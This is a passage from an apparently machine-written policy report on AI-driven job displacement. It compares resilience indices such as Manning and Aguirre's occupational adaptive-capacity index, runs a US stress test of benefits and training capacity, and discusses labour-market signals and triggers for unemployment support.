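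Hafele and colleagues argue that more than 100 indicators are too many for policymakers to use, and give each of 25 EU countries a single score based on 27 indicators. A single score can hide differences between areas. In their results, Italy and Romania score highly for economic independence but poorly in the other five areas, including education and financial resilience.

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024, covers 174 countries. It combines four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Public finances and household savings are not among them. The index mainly measures readiness to adopt AI and benefit from it. That readiness could increase the shock, because firms in a well-prepared country can automate sooner.

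Jawad and Sala-i-Martin's index comes closest to covering the whole subject. It separates the ability to withstand temporary shocks from the ability to adapt to permanent ones, and covers both for governments, businesses and citizens. It includes benefits, savings, debt, retraining, labour mobility and trust. But it is still a proposal, with no country scores to compare with past outcomes.

### Manning and Aguirre's index of American occupations

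The most detailed index for AI and jobs, by Manning and Aguirre, scores 356 US occupations instead of countries. It combines four characteristics of the workers in each occupation. The evidence in the table comes from studies that Manning and Aguirre cite.

| Component | Measure | Evidence that it matters | Correlation with AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Typical liquid wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Provided half of Danish households' self-insurance after job loss | 0.59 |
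| Local density | Jobs per square mile where the occupation's workers are | Among the best predictors of earnings losses in Sweden | 0.43 |
| Skill transferability | Similarity to the skills other occupations need | A ten-point increase went with earnings losses 1–4% smaller | 0.23 |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score | Americans aged 55–64 were 16 points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44 | 0.15 |

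The index averages four components after capping extreme values, converting each component to a z-score and reversing the sign for age. The averages are then ranked, so an occupation with a score of 0.75 is better placed than the occupations of 75% of workers.

Skill transferability is the most complicated component. For occupation *i*, it is

*Tᵢ* = Σ *EⱼSᵢⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*) / Σ *Eⱼ*(1 + *gⱼ*),

where *Eⱼ* is the number of jobs in occupation *j*, *Sᵢⱼ* is how similar its skills are to those of occupation *i*, and *gⱼ* is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034. A clerk scores higher if her skills resemble those used in large or growing occupations.

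The index can show which workers are better placed than others, but not whether the whole workforce has become safer. Its formula divides by the total number of jobs, so the scores would stay the same if every occupation lost half its jobs. The savings component uses a logarithmic scale, so doubling everyone's savings would barely change the scores.

If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 18.6 million of the 37.1 million most exposed workers would be in occupations with above-median capacity, and 9.3 million in the bottom quarter. The actual figures were 26.5 million and 6.1 million.

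This reassuring result comes mainly from savings and density. The published correlations imply that the correlation between exposure and capacity would fall from 0.50 to about 0.30 without savings, and to about 0.06 with only skills and age. Density may protect people less from AI than it did from past layoffs, because a displaced clerk in a city full of offices has fewer alternatives if many of those offices are cutting the same jobs.

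Papanikolaou's (2025) *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, which responds to an earlier draft of that paper, argues that the weights should reflect how much each characteristic reduces the harm from job loss. It also suggests testing a version that counts home equity, the main form of saving for many households. It cites research on American workers from 1980 to 2010, which found that technologies that replaced labour reduced earnings regardless of age, while technologies that made workers more productive hurt older workers more, because many lacked the new skills. The right weight for age may therefore depend on how employers use AI.

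A replication, *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), used public data on local density, covered 388 occupations and found a correlation of 0.47, close to the original. Because it follows the same basic method, it supports the calculation but does not show that workers in high-scoring occupations fare better after layoffs. Manning and Aguirre tested other ways to build the index, but their main paper does not compare the index's scores with what happened to displaced workers.

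The index is also a weak guide to where help should go. Workers who combine high exposure with low capacity make up 3.1% to 5.2% of employment in 90% of metropolitan and smaller urban areas, so most places differ little. Density is an average for the whole occupation, so a secretary in Manhattan gets the same density score as one in Laramie, Wyoming.

### Why another version finds 3.3 million

In the version of their study for the book *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Manning and Aguirre put only 3.3 million workers in the group with high exposure and low capacity. That version covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce, compared with 356 occupations and 95.9% in the working paper. It includes 34.7 million highly exposed workers, while the working paper includes 37.1 million.

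The summaries of the two versions do not describe what else changed. Their coverage differs by about 4% of the workforce, or six million people. This alone would explain the gap only if almost half of those people were in the vulnerable group, compared with 4.2% of the workforce in the larger sample.

Another possible reason is that a large occupation crossed the cut-off. The 6.1 million workers are in only ten occupations, and three of these have capacity scores between 22% and 24%, just below the 25% cut-off: office clerks (2.5 million people), medical secretaries (831,000) and insurance sales agents (469,000). If the score for office clerks alone rose by a little over three points, the total would fall to 3.6 million.

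Changing the cut-off would have a similar effect. A cut-off of 20% would lower the total to 2.3 million workers, and 31% would raise it to 7.4 million. Interpreters and translators have an exposure score of 82%, the highest in the published list of the least adaptable exposed occupations. But the 6.1 million excludes them because their capacity score is 29%. The total is therefore a rough guide. The case for concern is stronger for occupations with capacity scores well below the cut-off, such as general secretaries at 14% and payroll clerks at 15%.

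### A stress test for the United States

A stress test can use the earlier example, in which five million American jobs disappear over 36 months, about 139,000 a month, and none return. Suppose the displaced workers earned $1,000 a week, 16% of those still looking find work each month, and their new jobs pay 70% of their old wage. Suppose also, as before, that one in four needs a training course.

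The analyst should set a limit for each system before running the test. In this example, household support reaches its limit when people run out of benefits before finding work. Claims processing reaches its limit when a backlog delays new payments past the 21-day standard. Training reaches its limit when displaced workers need more places than the main federal programme offers. The budget limit is an extra cost of 1% of GDP a year.

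**Household income.** Once the losses have continued for about a year and a half, around 870,000 displaced workers are looking for work at any time (139,000/0.16). Even if all of them had qualified for and claimed 26 weeks of benefits, about 300,000 would have used them up. If only half had ever received benefits, about 590,000 would have neither a wage nor unemployment benefits.

If every displaced worker filed a claim, new claims would rise to 1.14 times the normal level. The hypothetical agency in the earlier load test could process 1.33 times the normal level, so no backlog would build up. Real states may have less spare capacity, since they already make many first payments late.

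Each month, about 35,000 displaced workers would need a training course, but the federal programme takes only 16,700 new trainees. Even if it admitted only displaced workers, the queue would grow by about 18,000 a month.

By the end of the third year, households would be losing about $110 billion a year in pay, about $45 billion from unemployment and $65 billion from lower wages in new jobs. If taxes and benefits offset 34% of that loss, as in the older American stabilisation estimate, the government budget would bear about $37 billion a year, or 0.1% of GDP.

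Training reaches its limit first, in the first month. Benefits start to run out after 12 weeks in the states with the shortest maximum and after 26 weeks in most others. Claims processing and the budget do not reach their limits. The result for training depends heavily on the share of people who need a course. If that share were 12% instead of 25%, the programme would have just enough places, provided nobody else used them.

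The shortage of courses would also make the other problems worse. If the 18,000 people a month who cannot get a place found work at half the normal rate, the number of displaced workers looking for jobs would eventually rise from about 870,000 to 980,000. The number who had used up 26 weeks of benefits would rise from 300,000 to 400,000. An index that scores training and benefits separately would not show this effect.

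Based on the test, a good first step would be to extend these workers' benefits from 26 to 52 weeks. This would cost about $4.6 billion a year if everyone claimed $450 a week and the longer benefits did not slow their job search. The budget could easily cover that, and the extension would help people while colleges hired teachers.

The next table changes the scenario. In the recession version, ordinary layoffs also rise by half and hiring slows for everyone.

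| Result | Five million jobs over 36 months | Five million jobs over 12 months | Over 36 months, starting in a recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for courses, compared with current intake | 2.1 times | 6.2 times | At least 2.1 times |
| New claims, compared with normal | 1.14 times | 1.42 times | 1.64 times |
| When new claims start to miss the 21-day limit | Never | After 7 months | After 9 weeks |
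| When benefits start to run out | 12 weeks in some states, 26 in most | Same | Same |
| Yearly cost to the government | 0.1% of GDP after three years | 0.2% after one year | 0.5% after one year |

Training is the first limit in all three versions, which makes that finding more credible, but the second limit varies. In the recession version, claims become late before benefits run out in any state, so hiring caseworkers would be more urgent than extending benefits.

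These are national averages, and some states would reach their limits sooner. The test also leaves out people who stop looking for work, falling sales at local shops, and lost tax revenue in towns and states that have to balance their budgets, all of which would make the results worse. A full version would use a tax and benefit model with data on individual households, since an average cannot show who has savings.

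### Choosing between an index and a stress test

An index is easier to communicate than a stress test. Hafele and colleagues point out that GDP became part of many laws and financial decisions partly because it is a single number. A poor ranking can attract attention that a spreadsheet of claims and training places would not. An index can also use public data to cover many countries, including those without a household tax and benefit model.

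An index is easier to test against a real shock than a stress test is. It gives every country a score in advance, so researchers can later compare the scores with what happened, as they did with pandemic preparedness. A stress test predicts what would happen in one scenario, and that exact scenario will probably never occur. Researchers can still check parts of the prediction, such as how quickly displaced workers find jobs.

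The main weakness of a stress test is that it can miss a danger left out of its scenario. In July 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the EU's stress test, whose scenario did not include a government default. Dexia held large amounts of southern European government bonds and needed a rescue that October. A finance ministry testing its own benefit system would be similarly tempted to choose a mild scenario. Publishing several scenarios, including one chosen by an independent body, would help.

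The assumptions in a stress test are easier to challenge than those in an index. A critic who thinks that 10% of displaced workers need training, not 25%, can change that figure and see whether the result changes. A critic of an index has to argue about whether savings deserve a weight of 25% or 30%, and there may be no evidence to settle that.

A stress test is therefore better for deciding what to spend money on. An index is more useful for choosing which countries, regions or occupations to examine first, provided it shows the lowest score alongside the average.

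A stress test can use the same data as an index without weighting it. With Manning and Aguirre's data, savings would determine how many weeks a household can pay its bills. Skills and local density would affect how quickly a displaced worker finds a job, and age would affect the chance that they stop looking.

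## Monitoring displacement and setting triggers for action

A stress test can show which system would reach its limit first, but not whether a wave of job losses has begun. Officials can review household savings, public debt, training places and benefit rules once a year because these change slowly, but they need to check layoffs and hiring weekly or monthly, since both can change within weeks.

Measures that take longer to start need earlier warning. Suppose a clerk in Florida loses her job in early January and her 12 weeks of benefits end in late March. A rule that uses the average unemployment rate for January to March cannot start extra payments until April, when the government publishes the March figure. In a state with 26 weeks of benefits, the same rule could start them about three months before her benefits ended.

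Such a rule is a trigger, a threshold that lawmakers fix in advance and at which support starts or expands automatically.

### What each fast signal can detect

| Signal | Frequency and delay | Coverage | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benefit claims | Weekly, five days late | People who apply for unemployment insurance | Misses people who do not qualify or apply |
| Hiring rate | Monthly, about five weeks late | Government survey of about 21,000 workplaces | Does not show occupations or why hiring changed |
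| Layoff notices | As employers file them, usually 60 days before the layoffs | Large layoffs at firms with 100 or more staff | Misses small firms and gradual cuts |
| Payroll records | Weekly or monthly, two to four weeks late | Clients of one payroll company, with about a fifth of private employees | Clients may not be typical employers |
| Job postings | Daily, a few days late | Vacancies advertised online | One advert may mean ten jobs or none |
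| AI usage data | Every two weeks for the Census Bureau's survey | A large sample of US employers | Use of AI does not show that anyone lost a job |
| Unemployment and employment rates | Monthly, about three weeks late | Government survey of about 60,000 households | Too few people in most occupations and small areas |

In the flow model used earlier, unemployment claims roughly track the rate at which people lose jobs, and the hiring rate reflects how easily they find new ones. An alarm based only on claims would therefore miss a slump in which employers stop hiring but lay off few people.

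The fast signals also need to be checked against employers' tax filings, which cover nearly all jobs but arrive about half a year late. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its monthly payroll survey with those filings, it lowered its count of US jobs for March 2025 by about 900,000. An error of that size could easily hide a modest effect of AI on employment.

### What the signals show in late 2026

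US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected payrolls to grow by 90,000, and that the government lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The monthly payroll figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so the November fall alone is weak evidence of a slowdown, but the revisions make one more likely.

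| Indicator of AI's effect | Reading |
|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI, counted by Goldman Sachs | 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 38,579 in May 2026; 1,265 in October |
| Goldman's estimate of the net loss in industries AI affects | About 11,000 jobs a month, as of June 2026 |
| Construction jobs linked to data centres, compared with the normal trend | 319,000 more since 2022 |
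| US workplaces using AI | 25.0% |

Goldman's count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Goldman's estimate of the net loss is larger, but the middle scenario for 2030 described earlier would require about 95,000 a month.

The construction figure does not cancel out the layoffs. It is an estimate of growth above trend, the jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few displaced clerks can work as electricians.

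Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, which is harder on people looking for work than on people who have jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Among workers displaced by AI, those aged 35 and older have suffered most and take about five weeks longer to find work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

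The effects may also be spreading. Goldman's analysts had seen them mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, but an October memo added finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). So far, the data fit weaker hiring in several fields better than a wave of displacement. The data cannot rule out a later wave, because the scenarios for 2030 barely differ before 2028.

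### Why employers' explanations can mislead

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out in a 2026 review that blaming AI is less embarrassing for a chief executive than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking executives how AI will save money.

Some firms cut jobs to pay for AI that does not do the work of the people they dismiss. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles layoff announcements, said in April 2026 that AI was taking the money for those roles whether or not it was replacing the jobs. An official might reasonably count such layoffs as caused by AI, but some of the work could return if the company changed its spending plans.

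Announcements can also miss much of the loss. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks and 12% of them leave each year. If software lets it stop replacing them, it will have 774 clerks after two years. It will have cut 226 jobs without laying anyone off, so neither Goldman nor Challenger would count them.

Losses at other firms are even harder to trace. A translation agency whose customers switch to AI may close without using AI itself, and its owner might truthfully blame weak demand. By autumn 2026, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason companies gave for job cuts that year. Some of the cuts blamed on those conditions could have been indirect effects of AI.

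Publicity may also affect how many companies mention AI when they cut jobs. Job cuts attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, much faster than the technology or its use could plausibly have changed. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, so a trigger should not depend on this count.

Two bills would improve the records of AI-related layoffs. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), one would require large employers and federal agencies to report these layoffs to the Department of Labor, and the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would track layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Standard questions would help, but employers would still have to judge their own reasons for layoffs, and neither bill would easily capture people whom firms never hired.

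A better method is to compare similar firms that adopt AI at different times. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a proposal for the Department of Labor, recommends linking data on AI adoption with data on wages, hiring and turnover. A small group of independent experts would then analyse the data and report regularly to Congress and the public.

### The dispute over young workers

The strongest sign of an AI effect comes from payroll records, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. They found no such fall in less exposed occupations, and exposure made little difference among older workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 study from the same Stanford research group estimated employment at ages 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations to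 be about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

Brookings describes research with contrary findings. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in the government's household survey that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Frank and colleagues also found that exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT.

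These results can all be correct. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. If firms mainly stop hiring beginners, youth employment in the occupation can fall while its unemployment rate hardly changes. The survey also includes too few young people to give precise results for narrow groups of occupations.

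The cause of the decline in postings is also unclear. Interest rates could have started it and AI prolonged it. Exposed occupations also differ in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home. The Danish study mentioned earlier, which found no link to firms' adoption of AI, also suggests other causes.

If the 13% and 19% figures are comparable, the gap has widened since the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in 2024, which makes interest rates a less convincing explanation on their own. A stronger test would be whether youth hiring falls further at firms that adopt AI than at similar firms that do not. Meanwhile, whatever the cause, colleges and benefit offices have reason to prepare for more young jobseekers.

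### How existing triggers work

The United States already has a trigger for longer unemployment benefits. Under the permanent Extended Benefits programme, a state pays 13 more weeks if its insured unemployment rate averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. This rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits as a share of the jobs that unemployment insurance covers.

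The threshold is much harder to reach than it looks. If only a quarter of unemployed people receive benefits, as in the earlier national estimate, an insured rate of 5% corresponds to total unemployment of roughly 20%. The share of unemployed people who qualify normally rises in a recession, so the actual figure would be below 20%. But a state that makes benefits harder to get still makes its own trigger less likely to activate.

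States can add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate. It provides 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits at 6.5% and 20 weeks at 8%, if the rate is also at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. In a state where unemployment rose from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the extra weeks would stop after about two years because the rate would no longer be higher than in either earlier year. Requiring a recent increase suits a recession better than the permanent loss of an occupation.

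The Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 as a trigger for payments to households, reacts sooner. It signals a recession when

*ū* − *ū*ₘᵢₙ ≥ 0.5 percentage points,

where *ū* is the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months and *ū*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. If the lowest average was 4.0%, the rule signals a recession at 4.5%.

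The Sahm rule identified past American recessions early, but it also triggered in summer 2024, and no recession followed. Part of the rise in unemployment came from immigrants and others entering the labour force, not from layoffs.

A slow wave of displacement might never trigger the rule. If unemployment rose by 0.1 percentage points every quarter, it would climb from 4% to 6% in five years but never be more than 0.4 points above its lowest level of the past year. A trigger for AI therefore needs a fixed unemployment level as well as a measure of change.

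According to Senator Bennet's office's *UI Section by Section Summary* (2025), a 2025 Senate bill would have provided 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the three-month average of state or national unemployment reached 5.5%, or when the national average met the Sahm condition. An insured unemployment rate of 5% would also have triggered the extra weeks. The federal government would have paid the full cost instead of half.

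### The triggers proposed in 2026

In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a broader bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Under the bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would also set national minimum standards and create an allowance for gig workers and others without ordinary unemployment insurance (Senate Finance Committee, 2026, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*). A separate Transition Wages programme would support displaced workers while they retrained.

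An 8.5% unemployment threshold would take effect late without lower thresholds before it. The Great Recession began in December 2007, but unemployment did not reach 8.5% until March 2009. A clerk who lost her job in early 2008 would have used up 26 weeks of benefits months before then. The 5.5% threshold in the 2025 bill would have taken effect in about July 2008.

A serious but narrower AI shock might not reach either threshold. In the middle scenario for 2030, about four million cognitive jobs disappear, but national unemployment is only 4.6%. In the high scenario, unemployment is 11.9%, which is above both thresholds.

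Blake reported that the Senate bill was unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A House bill described by Osmonbekov would tie a tax on large AI companies to the unemployment rate. The companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text that language models process, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Because the rates would depend on total unemployment, the companies would also pay more in a recession they had not caused.

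OpenAI proposed automatic support in April 2026. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* recommends first making existing programmes work properly at scale, then expanding cash, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. OpenAI did not suggest numbers for the thresholds, and *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged many of the company's proposals politically implausible unless the disruption became severe.

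The requirement that AI cause the disruption is a weakness. Officials would have to determine whether AI was the cause before they could pay anyone, and companies that sell AI would have an interest in the answer. A clerk who loses her job needs the same rent money whether her employer blames software or weak sales. It would be simpler to base income support on job loss itself and use evidence about AI to decide which training to offer.

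Two other groups want governments to plan their responses ahead of time. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute host the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, which intends to publish policy playbooks as evidence arrives, and a final report in 2027, according to City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026). The commission's website says the playbooks will cover several possible AI futures. To connect indicators to the playbooks, the commission will have to specify which readings call for which policy, which its announcement does not yet do.

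SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the December 2026 report of a task force run with the chipmaker Nvidia, recommends setting measurable thresholds in advance to trigger support that grows with need. It also recommends a data partnership run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The report calls for governments to design or adopt its policies within 12 to 24 months, but its summary doesn't specify any thresholds either.

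### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good signal produces many false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a wave of displacement begins in one quarter out of 40, or once every ten years on average. Suppose also that a signal catches 90% of these waves but gives a false alarm in 5% of other quarters.

| Over 400 quarters | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An episode begins | 9 | 1 | 10 |
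| No episode begins | 19.5 | 370.5 | 390 |
| Total | 28.5 | 371.5 | 400 |

Only 9 of the 28.5 alarms are real, or about 32%. The signal is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that an episode has begun from 2.5% to 32%. But a government that treated every alarm as real would be wrong about two times in three.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more episodes. If a stricter version caught 70% of episodes instead of 90%, and sounded in 1% of other quarters, about 64% of its alarms would be real.

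Waiting for a second signal to confirm the first can also reduce false alarms. If both signals were equally accurate and their errors were independent, about 89% of joint alarms would be real. But claims and job postings both respond to ordinary recessions, so they often give false alarms at the same time. If the second signal also went off in 40% of the first one's false alarms, only about 51% of joint alarms would be real. Signals that measure different things, such as layoff notices and hiring, are therefore more useful together than two counts of layoffs.

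Nobody can yet know how accurate such a signal would be for AI. The United States has had six recessions since 1980 and no wave of AI displacement. Even a signal that caught all six recessions could have a true success rate of only about 61%, because a signal with that rate would catch all six 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Officials should repeat the calculation assuming the signal is less accurate.

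### Matching the response to the evidence

A government can limit the cost of mistakes by starting with cheap steps and adding expensive ones as evidence accumulates. The table gives an example. The first cost assumes 3,000 caseworkers at $100,000 a year each.

| Stage | Evidence | Response | Cost per quarter if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One fast signal passes its threshold | Train 3,000 caseworkers, survey employers and ask colleges to plan courses | About $75 million |
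| 2 | A different kind of signal agrees | Add 13 weeks of unemployment benefits | About $1.4 billion |
| 3 | The employment rate also falls | Extend benefits to 52 weeks, start wage insurance and pay for the planned courses | Higher, but few false alarms should get this far |

Extra weeks of benefits are fairly cheap in a false alarm because few people need them. If all of the roughly 1.8 million Americans on regular state benefits could claim for 26 weeks and 24% of claimants found work each month, about 240,000 people at a time would receive the extra weeks. At $450 a week, this would cost $1.4 billion a quarter. If layoffs rose by half and monthly hiring slowed to 16%, the cost would eventually rise automatically to about $4.2 billion a quarter.

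By contrast, paying $1,000 to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost $270 billion even if the alarm was false. Such payments need much stronger evidence, or a cause as obvious as the pandemic.

Waiting can also harm workers. If stage 2 came a quarter after stage 1, a clerk with 12 weeks of benefits could already have used them up. States where benefits last only a short time should therefore extend them at the first alarm. A government also needs a way to act when there is no alarm, since even the signal in the example misses one episode in ten.

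Support should end gradually as well. If extra benefits start at 5.5% unemployment and stop at 5.4%, small errors in the data could switch them on and off repeatedly. Ending them only once unemployment falls to 5.0%, or has stayed below 5.5% for several months, would prevent this.

### National rates can hide concentrated losses

The United States has about 2.5 million office clerks. If a quarter of them (625,000 people) lost their jobs within a year and none found another, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.4 points, too little to trigger the Sahm rule.

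State triggers catch some local losses, but they can miss losses in one city when the state as a whole is prosperous. Benefit records could help detect these losses, because agencies already collect each claimant's occupation and address. Agencies could count claims by occupation and commuting area each month and compare the counts with those from the same month in earlier years.

More triggers bring more false alarms. If each of 356 occupations has its own trigger, with a 5% false-alarm rate per quarter, about 18 will go off every quarter by chance. An alarm for a single occupation should therefore lead only to stage 1, unless it persists or several related occupations show the same pattern. Claims that rise among payroll clerks, bookkeepers and insurance clerks at the same time are less likely to be due to chance.

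### Unemployment rates miss people who stop looking

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and another 25 are looking for work. Its unemployment rate is 4.0% (25/625). Then 30 workers lose their jobs.

| What the 30 displaced workers do | Unemployment rate | Share of adults with a job |
|---|---|---|
| All keep looking | 8.8% | 57% |
| 10 keep looking and 20 give up | 5.8% | 57% |

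With a threshold of 8.5% unemployment, the town gets help if its laid-off workers keep looking for work but not if some of them give up, although it has lost the same number of jobs either way. People who give up may need more help than those still looking. The insured unemployment rate has the same problem, since it falls whenever someone runs out of benefits.

A trigger could instead use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. The age limits remove most of the effect of retirement and longer education. This share would also fall when people leave work by choice to study or care for children, so it works best alongside the unemployment rate. Support would start if either unemployment rose far enough or this share fell far enough.

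### Protecting triggers from political change

Lawmakers can change a trigger just before people need it. In 1981, Congress abolished the national trigger for extended benefits and raised the main state threshold from 4% to 5%. A deep recession began the same year. States can also weaken the support that a trigger would extend. NELP says a growing number have sharply limited how many weeks of benefits they pay.

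The statistics that triggers rely on are vulnerable too. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. That autumn's government shutdown prevented the October household survey, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. A trigger therefore needs a rule for missing data. The *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a draft bill from Senator Bennet's office, would use the latest three months for which the government has published figures for every state.

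Permanent funding would make a trigger harder to undermine, because Congress would have to vote to stop the money instead of failing to approve it. An independent statistical office could calculate the readings and publish the method, so that outsiders could check them. But a threshold that nobody could change would be dangerous, since the first version may prove too sensitive or too slow. Lawmakers could schedule a review every three years and have any increase in a threshold take effect a year later, so that they could not remove support from people who had just lost their jobs.
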